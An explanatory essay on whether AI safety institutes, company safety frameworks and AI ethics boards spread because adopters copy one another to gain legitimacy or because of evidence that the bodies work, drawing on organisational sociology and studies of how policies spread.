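# Do AI safety institutions spread by imitation or by evidence that they work?

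## The new institutions and what is being asked about them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Both date from 2023. By late 2026, at least ten national governments and the European Union had an institute, and twelve companies had a framework. A wave of ethics boards came before them. These are groups, inside or outside a company, that advise on or decide ethical questions about its AI.

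The institutes resemble one another, as do the frameworks, and most governments and companies adopted them before anyone could show that they made AI safer. These adopters may have recognised a sensible answer to a new problem and moved quickly, or they may have copied one another because having such a body had become part of looking responsible. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to found another one, though less directly than people often assume.

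### One example of each kind

Observers usually credit Britain with inventing the institute. The British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023, and by the end of the year had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute can test a model and publish what it finds, but it cannot order a company to hold the model back. Two other bodies fit this description less neatly. The EU's AI Office tests models but also regulates the European market, and Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre. Araujo and colleagues count both, partly because both act as institutes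 in international meetings.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework. It commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and has since become the main cataloguer of such frameworks. Its index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

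The best-known ethics board is the external council that Google announced in 2019 to advise it on AI. Critics objected to two of its members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. Other boards have lasted longer, and their powers vary. Microsoft's committee advises the company's leadership, while Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

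### A short timeline

- Late 2010s: Large technology companies set up ethics boards, Google's council among them.
- September 2023: Anthropic published the first safety framework.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Japan followed with an institute in February 2024.
- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have joined them since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Governments signed a statement of intent to support institutes and build networks between them.
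- October 2024: Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one.
- November 2025: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled within the year, to at least twelve.
- July 2026: The international network of institutes had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.
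- August 2026: Germany announced an institute of its own. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, trace the decision back to the Seoul statement.
- November 2026: New York State launched a research centre with a remit to test frontier systems independently, as Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reported.

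Institutes are still spreading and have begun to appear below the level of national government, but the number of developers with a safety framework has stopped growing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted twelve in September 2026, the same number that METR had counted nine months earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published a framework. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one from every company that signs it. Neither requirement applied when Anthropic published its first framework in 2023.

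### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these bodies tend to mix up three questions: why a government or company adopted the form, how closely the adopters resemble one another, and whether the body achieves its purpose.

Similarity is the easiest to measure. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Three elements appeared in all twelve, including provisions for accountability and for updating the policy, but only seven frameworks included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. This partial similarity does not show why the companies adopted these elements, because companies that face the same problem can reach the same answer separately, and these companies could also have worked from METR's own proposals.

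Confusing why an institute was founded with whether it works does more damage. An institute that a government copied from another country isn't necessarily for show, and the founders of an institute that does useful work didn't necessarily act on evidence. For example, if restaurant owners in one town are each deciding whether to put up a hygiene checklist in the kitchen, all four cases in the table below could happen.

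| | The checklist works | The checklist does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied from a neighbour** | The owner never asks why the items are there, but they happen to cover this kitchen's real hazards. Fewer customers fall ill. | The neighbour wrote the list around shellfish. This kitchen serves none, and its customers fall ill as often as before. |
| **Not copied** | The owner reads through a year of complaints, finds that the fridge runs warm and adds a daily check. Complaints fall. | The owner reads the same complaints and blames the fridge. The fault lay in the water supply. |

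Knowing whether a restaurant owner copied a list doesn't tell us whether the list works, though copying may raise or lower the odds. An owner who copies blindly may pick up the wrong list, or may benefit from a neighbour's ten years of mistakes without repeating them. We would have to study AI safety institutions to learn which is more common among them, because the restaurant example doesn't show it.

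Germany shows that an institution's row reveals little about its column. Pralle and colleagues write that the German institute draws inspiration from the British one, which puts Germany at least partly among the copiers. The institute began as a virtual body that borrows capacity from two existing federal agencies, and nobody can place it in a column yet because the government has not settled its exact scope, long-term legal form or location. It is also hard to infer the row from the column. For example, the collapse of Google's council shows a good deal about how Google chose its members, but very little about why it wanted a council.

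### What would count as evidence that a body works

The weakest grade of evidence that an institution works is its inputs, meaning its staff and money. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for the British institute until 2030, $10 million and around a dozen staff for the American one, and C$50 million for the Canadian. Funding and staffing show that a government is serious and limit what an institute can attempt, but an institute can have both and still have no effect.

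Outputs are what an institution produces, such as tests, reports, software and guidance. The British institute has published evaluation reports, an open-source testing platform and a report on trends in frontier AI, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates its accountability "adequate" because of these outputs. The network has produced a first shared guide for outside evaluators, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

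Outcomes are changes outside the institution, such as a company delaying or altering a release, or a harm being prevented. There is little evidence of outcomes, and broad comparisons tend to measure something else. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, and weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Readiness covers inputs and outputs, so a country can score well without having prevented any harm. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and without such records nobody can estimate how much harm an institution averted.

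Bengio and colleagues report evidence that is closer to an outcome. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests before release could not rule out that the models might help someone build a biological weapon. Test results therefore changed the terms of a release, which is what safety frameworks are meant to achieve. The evidence is still limited, because it rests on the developers' own reports and no one can observe what the three companies would have done without a framework. It is also unknown whether the safeguards ever stopped an attack. Because the tests were the companies' own, the case supports company frameworks but provides no evidence about government institutes.

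The first adopters had even less evidence. When Britain announced its institute in November 2023, there was no earlier AI safety institute whose record it could study, and Anthropic had been in the same position two months before. They could reason from theory or by analogy with industries that test dangerous products before sale. Those may have been good reasons, but they were not evidence about the results of this kind of institution.

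Time alone will not fix the shortage, because the harms these bodies exist to prevent are rare as well as severe, and a year without a catastrophe is to be expected with or without an institute. It is more practical to look for changed decisions, but to establish one an outsider needs to know what the company planned before the test, what the result was, and whether the result caused the change. Vague promises make this harder. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the wording of the twelve frameworks often makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. In a 2026 paper for the network, France's institute advised evaluators to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step, which would at least leave something to check afterwards.

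The date of adoption therefore matters. A government that founded an institute in 2023 had no outcome evidence to consult, but Germany, which decided in June 2026, had two and a half years of British experience to examine. Not all of that experience was flattering. In August 2026, Kahn (2026) asked in *A troubling rogue AI incident* whether an agency that others often hold up as a model was reducing AI's risks or posing new dangers of its own. If late adopters still take little interest in results, they can no longer justify this by saying that the institutions are new.

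### Terms for how a form spreads

Sociologists of organisations have studied this kind of spread for decades, and four of their terms recur in the debate. One is the organisational field, a set of organisations that deal with, watch and compare themselves to one another. The restaurants from the earlier example form a field with their suppliers, the local cookery school and the food inspector. In AI, the field includes the leading developers, the governments that met at Bletchley and Seoul, the institutes, and organisations such as METR that compare the frameworks.

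Diffusion is the spread of a practice or structure from one organisation or country to others, whatever their reasons for adopting it. A checklist that passes from one kitchen to another is an example.

Institutional isomorphism means that organisations in a field grow alike because of social pressures, not because the shared form performs better. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, called these pressures coercive, mimetic and normative. Among restaurants, a coercive pressure might be an inspector who expects to see a checklist, a mimetic one a nervous new owner's urge to copy the busy place next door, and a normative one the habits that every chef in town learned at the same school. They saw a paradox in this, because each manager acts rationally to change an organisation, yet all the organisations end up more similar. Since the definition includes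 the cause, resemblance alone can't establish isomorphism. Every kitchen in town also has soap, for example, but most likely because soap works, which would not count as isomorphism.

An organisation has legitimacy when those whose support it needs see it as proper and acceptable. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish two ways of having it, using a food company as their example. Shoppers never think to question an old, familiar company, while the state's food agency regularly inspects the same company and passes it. The legitimacy that depends on inspection is less secure, because the next inspection may go badly. Since legitimacy depends on how others perceive an organisation, it may not match how well the organisation performs. A checklist on the wall may satisfy the inspector even if the cooks ignore it. Sociologists call this gap between formal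 rules and practice decoupling.

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why forms like these spread. The first is legitimacy: organisations adopt a form because the people they answer to have come to expect it of a responsible organisation. The second is learning: they adopt or change a practice because of information about its results, from their own experience or from others'. The third is pressure or self-interest: they adopt a form because someone powerful demands it or because it benefits them, for instance by heading off a stricter rule.

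One adoption can have several of these causes at once. A government might found an institute both because its allies had one and because its officials had found the British test reports useful. The causes should still leave different evidence. If adopters were mainly learning, they should have asked what earlier institutes achieved and dropped or altered the parts that failed. If they mainly wanted legitimacy, they should have paid more attention to who else had an institute. If they were mainly responding to pressure, adoptions should cluster around summits, new laws and the demands of large customers.

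## The case that they spread to gain legitimacy

Sociologists developed the legitimacy explanation more than forty years before the first AI safety institute, mainly to explain schools, hospitals and public agencies. Its central claim is that an organisation can gain from adopting a structure whether or not the structure does its job. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explained why organisations adopt such structures and what happens inside the organisations afterwards. In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell explained why organisations in the same field come to look alike.

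### Structures that people take for granted

Researchers who studied real organisations kept finding that staff often broke the rules, managers made decisions that nobody carried out, and inspectors worked to standards too vague to control anyone. These findings conflicted with the main explanation for formal structure, meaning an organisation's offices, written policies and programmes. Most theorists in the 1970s assumed that it exists because it coordinates complicated work efficiently. If formal structure often fails to govern the work, efficiency cannot fully explain why modern societies have so much of it.

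Meyer and Rowan proposed that many structures spread as "myths", by which they meant widely shared rules that turn a social purpose into a technical task and prescribe the proper way to do it. People accept these rules without first asking what results they produce. A myth can be true, and may begin as an especially effective practice in one industry that people write down and carry to places where nobody has tried it. Organisations then adopt the practice because laws, professional schools and public opinion treat it as proper. For example, personnel departments appeared in organisations of all kinds once psychologists had produced a theory of how to select staff and begun to certify specialists in it.

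Adopting the accepted structure protects an organisation from awkward questions and accusations of negligence. The owner of a building needs No Smoking signs to avoid such an accusation, whether or not anyone enforces them. Similarly, a company's economists can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes their analyses, and if the company's plan fails, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan concluded that organisations which build accepted elements into their structure gain legitimacy and resources and are more likely to survive, even if those elements don't make them more productive.

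Conforming to accepted rules wins an organisation support, but the rules may not fit its work. They are general, so a curriculum the government prescribes may not suit a particular class. They also contradict one another, because they come from different parts of society. An organisation that refused to conform would lose support. Admitting that its structure does not fit its work would discredit the structure, and promising reform would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate.

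Decoupling avoids these problems. The organisation keeps the structure visible but lets people do the work as they see fit, as in the kitchen where the cooks ignore the checklist on the wall. In a large organisation, decoupling also makes the gap between the structure and the work harder to notice. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not watch them closely. They describe goals in terms of activity instead of results, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and they either do not collect performance data or keep it out of sight.

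Such an organisation keeps going through what Meyer and Rowan called the logic of confidence and good faith, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also tend to accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than constant checking. An inspection might uncover the gap, and even asking for one implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. Organisations that depend on legitimacy therefore try to minimise evaluation or turn it into a ritual. For instance, the American federal government was interested in evaluating social programmes that it only partly controlled, but usually did not evaluate those it controlled completely.

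None of this has to involve fraud. People who believe in the structure often work informally to make sure the job gets done, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations serve society well. They also didn't think the argument applies equally everywhere. Buyers can inspect a car, so a car maker depends heavily on its product. Nobody can inspect a school leaver in the same way, so a school depends much more on having the recognised teachers, classes and certificates. The legitimacy explanation therefore fits AI safety bodies better if outsiders find it hard to judge what those bodies produce.

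### Three pressures within a field

DiMaggio and Powell asked the narrower question of why organisations in the same field grow more alike as the field takes shape. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) traces Powell's interest to 1979, when he watched Yale students arrive on campus in jeans and bright colours, then change into navy jackets before their interviews with consulting firms. The students believed that employers would not otherwise take them seriously, and the head of an organisation that needs a grant can reason the same way.

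Their research on New York's public television station, WNET, shows how coercive, mimetic and normative pressures can work together. The station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it was under coercive pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. It also faced mimetic pressure, because uncertain organisations tend to copy their competitors, and normative pressure, because professionals carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Consultants then advised the station, which had many small autonomous departments, to reorganise from the top down. According to Harrison, the aim was to make a sleepy nonprofit "seem modern", and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. The case illustrates the theory but does not test it, since the station might also have run better afterwards.

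DiMaggio and Powell turned the idea into about a dozen hypotheses, two of which matter most for AI. These two hold that an organisation copies others more when it is unsure which means produce which ends, and when its goals are ambiguous. An organisation that cannot tell from its own results whether it is doing well needs some other guide, and the practices of respected peers are easy to observe. When people inside the organisation disagree about its purpose, copying also spares them an argument about it.

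Later studies found that organisations mostly imitate others that are similar to them, successful or prestigious, and that ideas travel through shared board members and executives who change jobs. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews four decades of this research. In one of the studies it covers, Still and Strang followed a leading bank that was looking for practices to borrow. The bank tended to copy highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. Reputation and personal contact are poor substitutes for evidence of results, but they have some value, since a firm may have earned its prestige by performing well.

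### Early and late adopters

If organisations adopt a structure because others expect it, their motives should change as it spreads. In what researchers call the two-stage model, early adopters seek better performance and late adopters seek legitimacy. For example, the first restaurants in a town to put up a hygiene checklist would probably be those with a hygiene problem, and each would write its own list. The last would put one up because customers had begun to ask why they had none.

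Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker proposed the model in a 1983 study of how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with formal rules for hiring city employees. Many of its advocates came from elite families who had lost their hold on local office to immigrant-dominated political machines, so cities where that conflict was sharp had a particular reason to adopt it. A city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform in the early years, but predicted much less once the reform had spread widely. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that later cities were adopting what had become the accepted form of good government, whether or not they had the problem it was meant to solve.

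This is indirect evidence about motives, because the researchers could see that local conditions had stopped mattering but not what had replaced them. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, later described the process more fully. At first a few organisations work out their own, varied solutions to a problem. Then a consensus forms that the structure is valuable, often with the help of a "champion", someone with a stake in promoting it. A successful champion has to define a general problem that many organisations share, persuade them that the structure solves it, and have evidence that it has worked in at least some cases. In the final stage, new members of an organisation take the structure for granted because it was there before they arrived.

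Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) ran a larger test in *Customization Or Conformity?*, using survey answers and archival records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for continually improving an organisation's work. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took up the standard version and gained legitimacy. This is better evidence than the civil service study because the researchers looked at the form of the programme and at both kinds of benefit, instead of inferring the motive from a weakening correlation. But the study is observational, and hospitals that adopt early may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their efficiency.

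Research on company pay connects the model to decoupling. Westphal and Zajac studied long-term incentive plans, which tie a chief executive's pay to the company's results over several years. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that companies that adopted these plans late, under pressure from others' expectations, were less likely than early adopters to put them into practice. In a later study of companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares, Westphal and Zajac found more decoupling where top executives had power over the board, had decoupled before, or had social ties to companies that had. Decoupling can therefore spread between organisations, and its extent depends on who can hold executives to their commitments.

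Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, challenged the two-stage model with evidence from the same setting, quality management in American hospitals. They found that early and late adopters alike expected gains in both efficiency and legitimacy. The two hospital studies can be reconciled, because Westphal and colleagues studied the form of the programmes and their consequences, while Kennedy and Fiss studied the reasons for adopting them. A late adopter could have hoped to become more efficient but gained only legitimacy. Still, the finding weakens the case for inferring an adopter's motive from when it adopted. Germany founded its AI safety institute almost three years after Britain, but that alone is no reason to think its government cared less about results.

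### Full compliance that misses its purpose

Bromley and Powell argued in 2012 that decoupling has a second form, means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its own policy but fails to achieve its goal because the policy is a poor way to reach it. Their example is a university that uses a system to monitor the quality of its teaching and research. Staff fill in every form and managers read them, even though the university knows that the system is a poor measure of quality.

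The kitchen with the shellfish checklist has the same problem, even if its cooks complete it every morning. An inspector who checked only whether they had completed the checklist would pass the kitchen without noticing anything wrong.

Wijen argued in 2014 that this kind of failure is especially likely in what he called opaque fields, where outsiders have trouble seeing how causes, practices and results connect. On his account, rule-makers write rigid rules to make sure that organisations comply in substance, but in an opaque field people need room to adapt if they are to reach the goal, and stricter compliance leaves them less of it. Better enforcement can therefore make practice match policy while leaving it as far from its purpose as before, or further.

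This version of the theory fits AI safety better than the idea of a policy that nobody reads. A company could keep its promise to run every test its safety framework requires before a release, and publish the results, but the scores would understate the danger if the testers had not drawn out everything the model can do. This is a realistic possibility because several frameworks contain no commitment to draw out full capabilities. Government institutes could have the same problem. They may test carefully for harms that are easy to measure, while the harms that matter most arise when millions of people use a model for months.

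### The argument for AI safety institutions

The general theory supports a specific argument about institutes, frameworks and ethics boards:

1. Outsiders can rarely observe whether one of these bodies has reduced harm.
2. The people who create, fund and criticise these bodies disagree about what they are for.
3. Governments and AI companies answer to audiences that expect them to take visible action on AI.
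4. A recognised model of the right kind of body is available to copy.
5. When results are hard to observe, goals are in dispute, audiences expect action and a model is available, organisations tend to adopt the model because it marks them as responsible, whether or not anyone has shown that it works.
6. Therefore governments and companies have probably adopted these bodies largely to gain legitimacy.

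The claim about audiences has the firmest support, because signatories made public promises at the Seoul summit and would have to explain themselves if they had not acted on them. People also often disagree over goals. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its institute, and Google's ethics council collapsed over who belonged on it before it could settle its purpose. There is less disagreement on practical matters, and few people dispute that a developer should know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon.

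It is very hard to observe whether an AI safety institute has prevented a catastrophe. Its products are much easier to observe, since outside researchers can download a testing platform and find out whether it works. On Meyer and Rowan's scale, an institute's software is closer to cars, which are easy to evaluate, and its effect on public safety is at the other end, with school leavers.

The first adopters, Britain and Anthropic, had no ready model to copy. Meyer and Rowan do say that the building blocks of organisations are widely available in modern societies and take little energy to assemble, and in 2023 a founder could have combined a government laboratory with the familiar practice of testing products before sale. But they also say that organisations lose legitimacy when they innovate in important ways. Their theory therefore explains the followers better than the pioneers, as the two-stage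 model would also predict.

METR comes close to Tolbert and Zucker's description of a champion, since it supplied the original idea for the frameworks and has tracked their spread. A champion is also supposed to have evidence of success, which no one could provide in 2023. Companies adopted the frameworks anyway. This could mean that evidence matters less than Tolbert and Zucker thought, or that companies found the reasoning persuasive enough without it.

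The weakest step is the claim that these four conditions lead organisations to copy others in order to gain legitimacy. The same conditions make copying sensible for an organisation that cares only about results, because one with little information of its own can learn from others' choices. So the conditions give us reason to expect copying but do not show the motive for it. To identify it, we have to ask what else should be true if legitimacy is the main cause.

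If countries found AI safety institutes to gain legitimacy, their own circumstances should matter less to the decision as institutes spread. Britain and the United States, where leading developers work, founded the first ones, and the international network now includes Kenya, which has no such developer. This fits the theory, though a country that depends on models built abroad has its own reasons to want them tested.

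If institutes spread to gain legitimacy, their names and headline commitments should also converge while daily practice stays varied, and late adopters should keep closer to the standard version than early ones did. Germany's institute complicates this prediction because it draws on the British model but took a virtual form. It could be a borrowed label with little behind it or a sensible adaptation, and its founding documents would not settle which. It would help to know whether German officials had studied what the British institute achieved, and whether they chose the virtual form for that reason.

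The theory also implies that adopters will publicise what they do and avoid measuring what they achieve. The vague wording of many frameworks fits this, although cautious lawyers or uncertainty about the technology could also explain it. The French institute's advice that evaluators should first settle which decision a test will inform is some evidence against it, because an organisation that wanted to protect itself from evaluation would have little reason to recommend this.

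Finally, if these bodies spread to gain legitimacy, they should survive poor results and disappear when they stop bringing approval. Criticism of its members brought down Google's council before there were any results to judge it by. Tolbert and Zucker add that when nobody can show what a structure achieves, organisations are likely to abandon it once someone promotes a newer one for the same purpose. If governments replaced their institutes with a more fashionable body without examining what the institutes had done, that would be strong evidence for the legitimacy explanation. If a government closed or redesigned an institute because of what an evaluation found, that would be evidence against it.

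### Objections and replies

Many objections to the theory concern how researchers have tested it. Mizruchi and Fein argued in 1999 that researchers' measures of one of the three pressures could often measure another just as well. Japan, for example, founded its institute three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. From the timing alone, a researcher could record this as copying under uncertainty, as deference to a powerful ally, or as the shared outlook of officials who had attended the same summit. Mizruchi and Fein also found that researchers had favoured copying as the explanation, partly, they thought, because explanations based on power were out of fashion among American social scientists. Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest that copying may also be easier to study statistically than coercion.

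It matters which pressure was at work, even though each of them leads organisations to conform for reasons other than performance. A government that founds an institute because an ally demands it may not care about appearing proper. Tolbert and Zucker make a similar criticism of much of the research on symbolic compliance. Employers that set up grievance procedures to discourage lawsuits, or equal-opportunity offices to win government contracts, are calculating how to get what they need from powerful outsiders. An older theory, resource dependence, had already explained this behaviour. The legitimacy theory adds the claim that people come to see a structure as the natural thing to have, and few studies look for that directly.

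It is also uncertain how alike organisations become. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most studies assume growing similarity instead of measuring it, and usually examine the spread of a single practice. When researchers do measure similarity, the answer depends on what they measure. Kraatz and Zajac found that the programmes of American colleges grew more varied as the field matured. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a great deal of similarity among British public organisations when they measured compliance with what was expected, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. A statistical review by Heugens and Lander did find that all three pressures make organisations more alike. But nobody has settled which features should converge, at what level, or how much convergence is enough, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson argue makes the theory hard to prove wrong.

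METR found some elements in every safety framework, but only some frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. If a theorist takes the agreement as evidence of isomorphism and the disagreement as evidence of decoupling, no framework could count against the theory.

The best reply is to predict where the similarity will appear before looking for it. Meyer, Scott and Strang did something close to this with American schools in 1987. They found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels near the teaching, as the theory predicts, since outsiders see the administration and the work happens in classrooms. A comparable test for AI would compare the public structure of institutes or frameworks with their staff's daily work. Similar structures would fit the legitimacy theory better if the testing varied widely. Equally similar testing would suggest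 that the adopters had found a common technical answer or borrowed a working method.

A deeper objection, raised by Tolbert and Zucker, is that a structure should stop signalling that an organisation is serious once everybody knows it has little effect. They also doubt the common assumption that symbolic structures cost little. Creating one takes money and effort, so decision-makers must usually believe that it has some worth. Britain's £100 million, for example, would be a lot to spend on a gesture. Means-ends decoupling offers an answer, because nobody needs to know that the structure fails. Staff can believe in the work, do it well, and have no way of discovering that it achieves little. For AI safety, this makes the sincere version of the theory more plausible than the cynical one.

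Symbolic structures can also come to change practice. Edelman studied American organisations that responded to employment equity law by creating new offices and policies, at first without changing much else. The staff they hired tried to do their jobs, expanding the structures and interpreting what compliance required, and eventually practice changed. An institute that recruits dozens of skilled testers may come to affect practice in the same way, whatever its founders intended. In contrast, Maclean and Behnam described a company whose compliance programme had no influence over its sales staff. The programme made the company look respectable while unsound selling spread, until outsiders noticed and stopped trusting the company. Ethics teams inside AI companies have faced the same gap between their official purpose and daily decisions.

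Something other than legitimacy may explain adoption even where the two-stage model's predictions hold. Adoption often speeds up as a practice spreads, and later adopters often pay less attention to their own circumstances. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that this can happen without any concern for legitimacy, because organisations learn from one another or join a bandwagon. They recommend looking for other signs, such as changes in norms, shared beliefs or laws. Tolbert and Zucker themselves partly support the rival view. They suggest that decision-makers treat each earlier adoption as information about the structure's value, as in economists' models of information cascades, and so rely less on their own judgement as the number of adopters grows. A government that founded an institute because nine others had one might have been protecting its reputation, or it might have thought that nine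 governments were unlikely to be wrong.

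## The case that they spread by learning

In its strongest form, the learning explanation holds that the founders of the first AI safety institutions made a reasonable bet and that later adopters drew on their experience. On this account, the institutions look alike because everyone worked from much the same information. A government that treats other governments' decisions as information may be mistaken, but it is trying to get the answer right. Political scientists have tried for decades to distinguish this kind of copying from other kinds, mostly by studying how laws spread among cities, states and countries.

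### Four mechanisms of diffusion

In their 2006 introduction to a set of studies on the worldwide spread of economic and political liberalism, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett named four ways one government's choice can influence another's: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. Policymakers learn when others' experience changes their beliefs about what a policy does. Under competition, a government watches its rivals because their choices affect its own prosperity. An American state may hold down its welfare payments for fear that higher ones would attract poor people from neighbouring states. Coercion is pressure from a stronger party, as when the federal government threatened to withhold highway money from states with a low drinking age. Emulation, which some researchers call imitation, means copying another government to resemble it.

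Emulation is driven by the search for legitimacy, and competition and coercion by pressure and self-interest. Learning and emulation are the hardest pair to separate, since both involve watching someone else and doing the same. Shipan and Volden (2008) illustrate the difference in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* with two children. One learns to avoid a hot stove by seeing what happens to somebody who touches it, while the other jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

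In most data the mechanisms look the same, because each can make a government more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden therefore looked for a case where they could measure each one differently. They studied how the 675 largest American cities adopted three kinds of antismoking rule from 1975 to 2000, covering government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to tobacco. For each year they estimated the odds that a city without a rule would adopt it, controlling for income, education, the state's smoking rate, tobacco lobbying and other local conditions.

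| Mechanism | What they measured | Change in a city's odds of adopting, tested alone | Tested with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already had the rule | 49% higher for every ten percentage points | 38% higher |
| Competition | Nearby population without the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for an increase of one standard deviation | 26% lower |
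| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city had the rule | Three times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| Coercion | Whether state law barred cities from acting | 94% lower | 94% lower |

The competition figures reflect a fear that diners would drive to the next town to smoke. Coercion reduced adoption because the tobacco industry, which was losing in the cities, pressed states to pass laws that took the decision away from local governments. The imitation effect shrank most when the mechanisms were tested together. Much of what had looked like imitation of a larger neighboring city was part of a wider response to what cities across the state had done.

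Shipan and Volden also used timing to separate the mechanisms. A city that wants to resemble a leader should copy it soon or not at all, whereas information about a policy's results should stay useful for years. When they measured the same influences with a two-year delay, the imitation effect fell by almost half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities also responded more to the experience of others and less to a bigger neighbour, which Shipan and Volden attribute to those cities' larger and more professional staffs.

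The study's weakness is that it doesn't measure results. Shipan and Volden used the term learning for the opportunity to learn, which they measured as the number of people in the state who already lived under a rule. They justified this by noting that health researchers had found such rules effective and cities had almost never repealed them, so anyone who looked would mostly have seen success. They added that it would be harder to tell what cities had learned without such evidence. AI safety institutes lack it, so a researcher who used the number of existing institutes as a measure of learning would be assuming that they spread by learning.

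### Evidence that governments respond to results

*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) offers a better test because it measures success directly. It covers the Children's Health Insurance Program, under which American states insure children from poor families. Volden paired each state with every other state for each year from 1998 to 2001, and checked whether the first had changed its programme to resemble the second's. He defined success as reducing the share of poor children without insurance. States copied successful programmes more often than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut a programme's costs, and for changes made by legislatures instead of administrative agencies.

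Boehmke (2009) showed in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* that the usual version of Volden's method of pairing states can severely overstate copying. If some states act early and others late, the late ones will appear to follow the early ones even when each decides alone. This casts doubt on estimates of how much states copy. It is less of a problem for comparing successful and failing models, because the bias should inflate the apparent influence of both. The comparison could still mislead if the successful states also tended to be the early ones.

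Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, corrected for this problem by dropping every pair in which there was nothing yet to copy. He studied cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries, and recorded whether unemployment fell after each cut and whether the governing party gained or lost votes at the next election. Averaged over all governments, neither outcome made other countries more likely to cut benefits, which on its own would suggest that governments do not learn.

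Gilardi's results changed when he separated governments by party. If unemployment had fallen in a country that cut benefits, an entirely left-wing government became about seven percentage points more likely to follow it. Right-wing governments, which favoured cuts anyway, showed no detectable response to unemployment, but became about four points more likely to follow a country if the governing party there had done well in elections. The two lessons often conflicted, since the news was good on both unemployment and votes in fewer than a fifth of the cases.

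Selective attention of this sort need not be irrational. Gilardi gives the example of three policymakers who disagree about whether tax cuts raise revenue. One is fairly sure they reduce it, one is confident they raise it, and one has no firm view. All three see the same ten results, which point strongly to a rise. If each revises their opinion exactly as probability theory requires, the sceptic still expects a loss, though a smaller one, the enthusiast's view hardly changes, and the undecided policymaker now leans slightly towards expecting a gain. Similarly, two ministers could read the same report from the British institute and make opposite decisions because one already thought catastrophic risks from AI were remote and the other thought they were close. A government that decides not to copy the institute has therefore not necessarily ignored the evidence.

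The finding about votes suggests that learning can spread bad policy as well as good, because a government that studies others' experience may look at what a policy did for the politicians who introduced it. If ministers founded an institute because they saw the British one win praise at Bletchley Park, they learned about its effect on legitimacy rather than on safety. This would still count as learning if the term means responding to information about results, since that definition covers political results as well as safety results.

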